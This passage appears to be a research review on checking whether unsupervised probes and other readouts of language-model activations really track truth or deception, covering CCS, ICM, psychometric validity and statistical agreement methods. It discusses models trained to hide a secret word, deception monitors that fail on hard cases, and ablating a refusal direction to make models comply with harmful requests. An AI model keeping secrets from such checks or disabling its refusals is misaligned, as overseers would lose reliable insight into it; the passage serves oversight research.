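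Developers can use the rules of logical consistency to test a finished readout for contradictions, or to fit a new readout whose outputs contradict each other as little as possible. Most published work is about fitting, in the hope that few things in a model's activations other than truth satisfy these rules.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It needs only a set of yes-or-no questions, without their answers:

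1. Write each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions form a contrast pair.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
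4. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a score p between 0 and 1 and makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to one. A probe could achieve this by scoring everything at 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if one of the two scores is close to zero.

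Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a score of 0.8 and the "No" version 0.3. The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues average p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.75, or "Yes". Other scores for the same pair would give these losses:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
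| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the last one amounts to denying that cats are mammals. Even if CCS finds a direction that separates true from false, the loss doesn't determine which end of it means "true".

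Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS, a probe fitted without labels, got 71.2% of the answers right. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels got 83.7%. It is surprising that CCS did better than the models' own answers, though the gain is modest and the models are old.

Burns and colleagues also tried to separate the knowledge in a model from its output. They put absurd questions and answers before the real question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that CCS reads knowledge missing from the output, because most of the other models were unaffected and sensible answers in the same place had much the same effect as absurd ones. The researchers concede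 that accuracy may have dropped simply because the added text was unfamiliar.

The consistency rule also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that subtracts the activations for one version of each question from those for the other, then takes the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). This method doesn't use the consistency rule and scored 70.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from writing the questions as pairs.

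### Other features that obey the same rules

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to whether the answer is true. For example, a probe could score the "Yes" version of a question 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two scores always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

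In their second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues start from any existing probe and replace each score p with 1 − p on some chosen questions. The cat pair's scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1.1, so the consistency term stays at 0.01. In the original loss, the confidence term falls from 0.09 to 0.04 because it rewards only scores near 0. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by also rewarding scores near 1, so the swap leaves the loss unchanged. By choosing which questions to swap, one could turn an accurate probe into any other classifier without changing the loss.

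The theorems show that such probes exist, but don't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, then randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS, PCA and a clustering method all dropped to about 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and clustering had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". CCS's results varied with the random starting point, and many of its probes sorted the two words perfectly.

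A linear probe can do this at low loss by detecting a combination, as commenters on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post worked out. It scores high on "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" and low on the other two. Language models seem to represent such combinations along directions of their own, which subtracting the averages in step 3 doesn't remove. A plain "Banana" detector would violate consistency, because both versions of a review end in the same word and would get the same score.

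Opinions are a more realistic test than "Banana" because real texts contain them. When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's view chosen at random, the methods predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

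In a subtler version, Alice sorts texts by topic and dislikes capitalism, so she gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company. The prompt explains this but doesn't say what Alice thinks of the given text. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate, and the instruction-trained model was unaffected. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the right answers could be read from the activations.

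These results are evidence that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent, but weaker evidence that they find a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review experiment the probe may just check whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the prompt. They also tried to show that CCS can learn the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

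The defence of CCS is that a model may have few truth-like features. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns argues that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover superhuman beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues say he also thinks one could list the few candidates and identify the model's own knowledge among them. They reply that the list could be long, because the model may represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people about as consistently as its own. Even with a short list, it isn't obvious how to choose. They are over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of consistency methods.

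I think the second number is the interesting one, since it leaves room for methods with stricter rules or better normalization.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is one attempt at the latter. The method groups similar contrast pairs and normalizes each group separately, which removes distractions shared by a whole group. In later tests by Canavan and colleagues, it did not appreciably improve accuracy on maths problems whose prompts included a professor's opinion.

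### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a second requirement, that the labels make sense together as examples of one concept. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it isn't a readout. But it produces labels without human help, and a developer could use them to fit a probe or train a reward model.

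ICM gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D), called mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true". The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

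1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to an example that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.

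A change that lowers U by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and less than a 1% chance once T reaches 1. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a poor start. The method can also revisit examples, which lets it correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Consistency requires exactly one "true" in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability is highest for the set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, because this set fits the model's concept of "harmless". Because the score depends on the meaning of the words, it also determines which label is "true",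 which the CCS loss could not do.

The researchers trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with CCS probes for comparison:

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
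| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

The last task matters most for hard cases, because the model is better at it than people are. Each pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, with gender reported by the writers themselves. Five annotators were only about 60% accurate on a test sample. ICM did almost as well as training on the correct answers, which people could not have supplied reliably from reading the posts.

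Wen and colleagues designed another task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Nothing in the prompt revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. The result shows that ICM can find a concept only if the model already associates it with the task. If a developer's concept of "harmful" differs from the model's, ICM will tend to produce labels that are consistent with each other but follow the model's concept.

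Logical consistency is again secondary, and Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability. Without logical consistency, results on the misconceptions task were only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness task the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels, probably because these agree more closely with the model's own understanding of the task. This is a drawback for validation, because a probe fitted to ICM's labels would probably share their errors, and checking it against more ICM labels would not reveal them.

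In their most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the assistant about as good on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It rated the assistant higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The researchers say that people still need to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended.

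### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are. In these datasets, truth is often the most prominent feature, half the examples are true, and every question has an answer the model can give. The team built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS, PCA and a probe fitted on easy labelled statements about which of two things is larger. Instead of ICM, they used a similar method that takes less compute and prompts the model with its own earlier labels over several rounds.

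**Prominent distractions.** The 8B model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a professor favoured a randomly chosen answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had odd punctuation added, and less than 2 when its tense was changed. The professor's opinion is probably more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

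Similar problems appeared with natural text. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in comments from news sites, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

**One-sided training data.** A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted on easy comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model, even though it was not trained on any computer commands. But the same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with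 balanced data. Without labels, a developer would not know which of these two cases applied.

These scores are harder to interpret because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector could therefore raise its score somewhat by recognizing the weaker model's style. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary, Canavan and colleagues add that methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length.

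Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On maths problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, as one would expect. But they did about as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, which the researchers call surprising.

**Questions without an answer.** The third dataset mixes solutions to maths problems with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good readout would give the political claims middling scores. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

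relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

with both kinds of claim weighted equally. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same average but the maths scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the political scores 0.1, it is 94%. On the 70B model, some methods ranked maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every label-free or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60% on relative confidence.

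The reasons differed by method. Some methods learned to separate maths from politics. The method that reuses its own labels classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Used as a reward, it would have trained a policy to take political sides, and nobody could have detected this from its good score on maths.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, hoping that at least some would track truth. They also tried mixing label-free training with easy labelled examples, which might steer the probe away from irrelevant features. Both methods helped only in some cases. For instance, an ensemble of PCA directions avoided the political distraction in the factual statements but not the toxicity distraction in the news comments.

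The team did not test stricter consistency rules or methods that fine-tune the model, so better results may be possible. They also did not test models that deliberately interfere with the readout. Their main warning is that if a developer uses a label-free method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people can't see, the method may appear to work until it fails catastrophically.

### Where labels enter label-free work

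These methods train without labels, but their other steps often use them. This is usually harmless in experiments, and the papers report it. However, a developer with no labels cannot copy those steps and so may not reach the published accuracy.

| Decision | How labels entered | What a developer could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer to read | Canavan and colleagues took the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems; Wen and colleagues reported the best layer for their CCS comparison | Fix the layer in advance or choose it on easy cases |
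| Which end of the direction means "true" | Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies on the test set; Canavan and colleagues took the end with the higher AUROC | Use conjunctions or a few easy labels |
| How many examples are true | Burns and colleagues balanced each dataset with its labels | Test how the method copes with unbalanced data |
| Final score | Every study compared its results with known answers | Nothing equivalent exists for unlabelled hard cases |

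Choosing which end of a probe means "true" after measuring its accuracy can make a useless procedure look good. Suppose half of a set of random probes are right 70% of the time and the other half 30%. Their average accuracy is 50%, but taking the better end of each probe raises it to 70%. When a probe serves as a reward, choosing the wrong end would make training favour false statements.

Choosing which direction of a probe to use takes few labelled cases. If the probe is right 71% of the time in one direction and 29% in the other, a majority vote over 11 labelled cases picks the right direction about 93% of the time. The developer must still assume that the direction has the same meaning on hard cases.

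Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to tell which side of the probe is true without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, exactly one of them should be true, so "A and B" should be false and "A or B" should be true. The false side is then the one where the probe puts "A and B". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method works only if the model can handle such compound statements and the probe already separates truth from falsehood.

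Labels can also influence a label-free method through the choice of prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, label-free methods on Chinchilla did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. The loss provides no basis for preferring that prompt, and the improvement can be measured only with labels.

### What a contradiction proves

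Checking consistency gives a minimum error rate on the hard cases themselves. Suppose a readout judges 1,000 hard statements and their negations, and gives both the same verdict in 120 pairs. Exactly one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 120 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 6%, are wrong. In the other 880 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

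The lower limit can be enough to reject a readout. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes classified at least 81% of science statements correctly, but at most 41% of the negated ones. If each statement has its negation in the other set, the probes must have labeled both statements true or both false in at least 40% of the pairs. A developer could have found these contradictions without knowing which statements were true, and could run the same test on statements about the minimum wage.

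A contradiction is weaker evidence against a readout that is meant to track what the model believes. People hold contradictory beliefs, and models may too. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable AI would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them is so demanding. An accurate readout of contradictory beliefs would contradict itself, so a developer would need other evidence to tell whether the contradiction comes from the readout or the model.

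Adding more rules exposes more errors and so raises the lower limit on errors, but it does not show what a consistent readout measures. Wen and colleagues' annotators never contradicted themselves about which blog post a man had written, but were right only about 60% of the time. A readout that predicted their answers perfectly would pass the same test.

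## Combining several imperfect measures

A readout that copies its annotators' judgments can be perfectly consistent, so a developer also needs to compare it with other kinds of measure. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because nobody can directly observe a trait such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to validate a test when no outside criterion is good enough to settle what it measures.

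In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if we only want to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, we have to consider alternatives, such as academic ambition. Other results can help us choose. If X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety would explain the pattern and ambition would not.

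The outside criterion may also be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. If a test disagrees with this rating, we have no general reason to side with the psychiatrist. Similarly, when a language model grades transcripts for deception, its verdicts are another measurement, and a developer also has to ask what they measure.

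### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. It checks that measures of the same trait by different methods agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different traits do not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

Discriminant validity matters because a score depends on the method as well as the trait. One example is a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between two wheel measurements of the same drive (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger in the wheel and hunger in the box correlated at only 0.48. A researcher had to measure thirst as well as hunger to discover that the wheel scores depended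 heavily on how each animal responded to the wheel.

To test a deception probe this way, a developer needs at least one more concept and one more method. Fiction is a good second concept, because a model playing a role often says false things without deceiving anyone. Suppose human judges rate the same transcripts for both concepts, with these invented results:

| Pair of measures | Same concept | Same method | Correlation |
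|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe and judges' deception ratings | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Deception probe and judges' fiction ratings | No | No | 0.45 |
| Deception probe and fiction probe | No | Yes | 0.70 |

The 0.50 is weaker support for the deception probe than it looks on its own, because the probe agrees almost as well with the judges' ratings of fiction, and much better with the fiction probe. Both probes may be responding to something like dramatic wording. Campbell and Fiske would also want the concepts to be related to each other in the same way whichever method measures them.

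Many psychological tests do badly by these standards. In one study that Campbell and Fiske review, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 variables. Only one variable had two sets of ratings that agreed better with each other than with ratings of different variables.

These comparisons are harder to interpret when the methods share a bias. If the probe and the judges both react to long answers, all the correlations between them rise, including those between different concepts. Campbell and Fiske conclude that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement beyond what the shared bias produces. This evidence can mislead if the bias affects only one concept. If the judges misunderstand deception and the probe was trained on their labels, the two will agree more about deception than about anything else, and the probe will appear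 valid.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods "reliability" and reserve "validity" for agreement between very different ones. By this standard, agreement between two linear probes trained from different random starting points shows reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' scores on a new personality questionnaire with their scores on an established one. Both methods rely on the model's answers about itself, so agreement between them would be fairly weak evidence of validity. The study's other test is better, because it compares the questionnaire with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts. The main ratings came from people, since language-model judges might share biases with the models they rate.

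### Probes, reports and behaviour

A developer who wants to know what a model believes or intends can use a probe, ask the model, watch what it does on other tasks, or alter its activations. These methods measure slightly different things and can share errors.

| Measure | What it records | Errors it may share with other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How closely activations resemble those of labelled examples | Mistakes in the labels; reactions to wording |
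| The model's own report | Its answer when someone asks | Reactions to wording; a trained habit of denial |
| Behaviour on other tasks | What the model does when the belief or intention matters | The same habit; mistakes by whoever judges the behaviour |
| Intervention | What changes when someone alters activations along the probe's direction | A direction fitted to the wrong concept; mistakes by the judge |

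Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared probes with self-reports in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and after each conversation turn they asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. "Wellbeing" is their name for a direction that separates responses written in a happy style from those written in a sad one, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

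The two methods agreed only weakly. For each of the 32 combinations of model and concept, the researchers compared the rating with the probe's score on the response just before the question. Even in the 13 combinations with a clear positive association, the probe's score explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. The probe's score at the start of the model's answer to the question explained 13.6%. This second comparison is less independent because the rating comes from the same activations, so the probe may have partly detected the number the model was about to give.

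Asking the question also shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much, so any interruption of this kind might do the same.

The ratings did no better on discriminant validity. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating's association was 0.10 with the wellbeing probe and 0.77 with the interest probe. Ratings of different states also tended to rise and fall together, while the probe scores taken before the question did not. This resembles the activity wheel, where the measurement method produced much of the agreement.

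Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings more than the probes because the probes passed two other tests. The probes' scores rose when the researchers told a model to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible, and altering activations along the probes' directions usually changed the model's responses as expected. Their reading is reasonable, but both tests concern expressed mood, and the probes may not measure anything deeper. The study also used only one wording for each rating question.

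A probe and a self-report may agree because both reflect the visible text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes earlier research in which a model seemed to know its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The model reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, mostly regardless of the real setting. Another model that saw only the text could guess the temperature just as well. A developer can run the same check on reports of deception. If another model can predict the reports from the transcript, they give little independent evidence to a judge who also reads it.

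Aoki and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The models weren't told that the score came from a probe. In the sentiment experiment, both the probe's score and the models' own ratings of the sentence became more positive, whether the feedback rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. The agreement between the two measures was therefore not evidence that the models had learned to control the probed state.

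Disagreement between measures is just as hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one trait fail to correlate, either test may be flawed, or the idea of the trait may be. Testing the measures on a case where the answer is known can help. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then tried to recover the word with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

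For models trained to give hints, an oracle trained on the ordinary version of Qwen named the exact word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret, although a probe could still find the word in the latter oracles' own activations. A developer who relied on an oracle trained on a model with the same secret could have concluded that there was no secret.

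Linear probes on the secret-keeping models identified the word almost perfectly, but Bersia and Gaintseva warn against overinterpreting this result. Examples from the same trained copies appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have recognized the copy instead of the word.

### Changing the activations

If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, steering adds a multiple of it to the activations h, and ablation removes whatever h contains along it:

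steering: h becomes h + αv

ablation: h becomes h − (v · h)v

If steering along a "deceptive" direction makes a model deceive more, changing activations along it can produce deception. If ablating the direction makes the model deceive less, the model was probably using it. Arditi and colleagues found both effects for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Adding their direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

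Altering activations along a probe's direction, like Xu and colleagues' zeroing of coordinates, tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. If the probe reads a feature that merely accompanies deception in the labelled transcripts, altering it should have little effect on whether the model deceives, however high the probe's AUROC.

Steering experiments need a comparison with other directions, since almost any large change to the activations affects the output. As a control, Martorell and Bianchi steered two small Llama models along 20 random directions matched in length to each probe's direction. Four of the eight probe directions changed the ratings more than any random direction. A direction with no special role would have a larger effect than all 20 about one time in 21, so chance is unlikely to explain four out of eight. The effects of the other four were not clearly larger than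 those of random directions, even though steering along most of the study's probes moved the ratings the expected way.

A developer should also run a discriminant test to check that steering along a deception direction leaves fiction, tone and refusal roughly unchanged. The test is needed because steering along a direction for fiction could make a model say more false things, which a judge might count as deception. Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because ablation may have no effect if the model represents the same information elsewhere.

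A developer can intervene on a hard case without knowing the right answer, but someone still has to judge the effect. Martorell and Bianchi had another language model judge which of two steered responses sounded, for example, happier. It picked the intended response 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the concept. No similar judge is available for a question like how the minimum wage affects unemployment. If ablating a "truth" direction changes the model's answer, the developer can see the change but can't tell whether the new answer is closer to the truth.

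Interventions are more useful when they target a belief with predictable consequences. If a direction in the activations represents the user's gender, reversing it should change the verb ending when the model translates the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French. A developer can write this prediction down in advance and check it without a judge.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

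Statisticians have shown how to estimate the accuracy of several measures when none is known to be correct. Suppose we have three yes-or-no measures, A, B and C, of whether a claim is true. Half of the claims are true, and each measure is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. Their errors are independent, so if A is wrong about a claim, B is no more or less likely to be wrong about it.

As with a readout and its grader, two measures with accuracies a and b agree in a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) of cases. It is convenient to rescale each accuracy to an edge, 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The formula then becomes

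2 × agreement − 1 = (edge of one measure) × (edge of the other).

Suppose the developer observes these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | Product of the edges |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the square of A's edge:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. The developer used no labels but had to assume that the measures beat chance. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing every measure's answers doesn't change how often they agree.

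If the assumptions hold, 1,000 unlabelled cases give a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points on A's accuracy. The developer would need about 145 trusted labels to get the same margin.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, give a more general method that allows more than two categories and different error rates for each. It works as follows:

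1. Estimate the label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these estimates as correct and calculate how often each measure makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every case, so that better measures count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two measures can be enough if the developer has two groups of cases with different proportions of positives. Within each group, the developer observes how often A flags a case, how often B does, and how often both do. This gives six frequencies for six unknowns, which are the proportion of positives in each group and two error rates for each measure.

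For instance, a developer might compare answers written under pressure to lie with answers written without it. Suppose measure A flags 58% of the first group and 26% of the second, measure B flags 56% and 32%, and the two flag the same answers in 44% and 16% of cases. If both measures beat chance, the only solution is that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second are lies, A is 90% accurate, and B is 80% accurate.

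Hui and Walter's method assumes that each measure has the same error rates in both groups and that the measures' errors are independent within each group. The first assumption is doubtful for lie detectors, since Cooney and colleagues' probes did much worse on planted secrets than on prompted lies.

### When every measure follows human opinion

Now suppose that A, B and C are all really measures of what people believe. They match human opinion on 90%, 80% and 70% of hard cases, and their departures from it are independent. Human opinion is right on 60% of these cases. The three measures still agree with each other on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, so the algebra still returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But A is right only when it matches a correct opinion or departs from a wrong one:

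0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The measures' true accuracies are 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. The calculation correctly estimated how well each measure tracks opinion, but the agreement rates do not show that opinion is the wrong target.

Requiring unanimity doesn't help much either. All three measures agree on 51% of cases. These verdicts would be right 98.8% of the time if the measures' errors were independent, but they are right only 59.8% of the time when all three track opinion. A developer who rewarded the policy only when all three agreed would feel safe but still reinforce a wrong verdict about two times in five.

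A good measure added to the set can appear to be the worst one. Let D be a measure that tracks the truth directly and is right on 90% of cases. D agrees with A, B and C on only about 56%, 55% and 53% of cases, because they are often wrong. The algebra then gives D an accuracy of 58%, the lowest of the four, and the method of Dawid and Skene could give it very little weight. All six agreement rates fit these mistaken estimates perfectly, so they give the developer no sign of the error.

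The developer can detect the problem only with a fifth measure, E, that also tracks the truth. Suppose E is 80% accurate, with errors independent of D's. D and E agree on 74% of cases, and now no single set of accuracies fits all the pairs. The developer estimates D's accuracy at 0.58 by comparing it with A and B, but at 0.90 by comparing it with A and E. From this mismatch, the developer can tell that there are two groups of measures, but not which group tracks the truth.

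To find out whether A or D is more accurate, the developer should get a few trusted labels for cases where they disagree, because one of them must be wrong. D would be right in about 87% of those cases, so a majority of 11 labels would agree with D more than 99% of the time. The labels must come from cases where human opinion could be wrong and someone has since established the answer.

### Shared errors between models

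Independence of errors is a poor assumption for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models erred at random, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. The models agreed far more often, and two closely related Llama models picked the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to share more errors.

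More accurate models also shared more errors. A developer who replaces a weak grader with a strong one may therefore get a grader that makes fewer mistakes but shares more of them with the model in training.

Newer work still finds shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models among the 15 could explain part of the gap, but shared errors must matter a great deal. On yes-or-no questions, 15 independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would have a correct majority 95% of the time.

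Models may also choose the same wrong option simply because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to distinguish this from a connection between two particular models. It measures how often both models in a pair give the same wrong answer, among the cases where at least one of them is wrong. It compares this rate with the one expected from how often other models give matching answers when they get the same questions wrong. If the pair exceeds the expected rate, the two models probably have something in common, and replacing one of them may help. If all models choose the same wrong option, adding another will probably not help.

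When two yes-or-no readouts are both wrong, they give the same answer, so a developer should measure how often this happens before combining them. If each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases with known answers and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10. If both are wrong on 60 instead, they share most of their errors. The overlap could be greater on hard cases.

Correlation also limits the benefit of averaging many scores. If k scores have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average is as good as

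k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent scores. With r = 0.5, 15 scores are worth fewer than two independent ones. This may be one reason why Canavan and colleagues' ensembles of probes helped only in some cases.

### A bound that doesn't need independence

When two yes-or-no readouts disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Therefore

error rate of A + error rate of B = disagreement + 2 × (share of cases where both are wrong).

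If two readouts disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. This holds on hard cases and requires no assumption about how the errors arise.

The error rates of three measures add up to at least half the sum of their pairwise disagreement rates. In the worked example, the pairs disagree on 26%, 34% and 38% of cases, so the error rates add up to at least 49%. The actual total is 60% if the errors are independent and 132% if all three measures follow human opinion, so the bound holds in both cases.

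The bound can disprove a claim that two readouts are both 95% accurate, but it can't confirm such a claim. Two copies of the same bad readout never disagree, so their bound is zero. A developer who wants a demanding test should therefore choose readouts that are likely to fail for different reasons.

### How scientists validated thermometers

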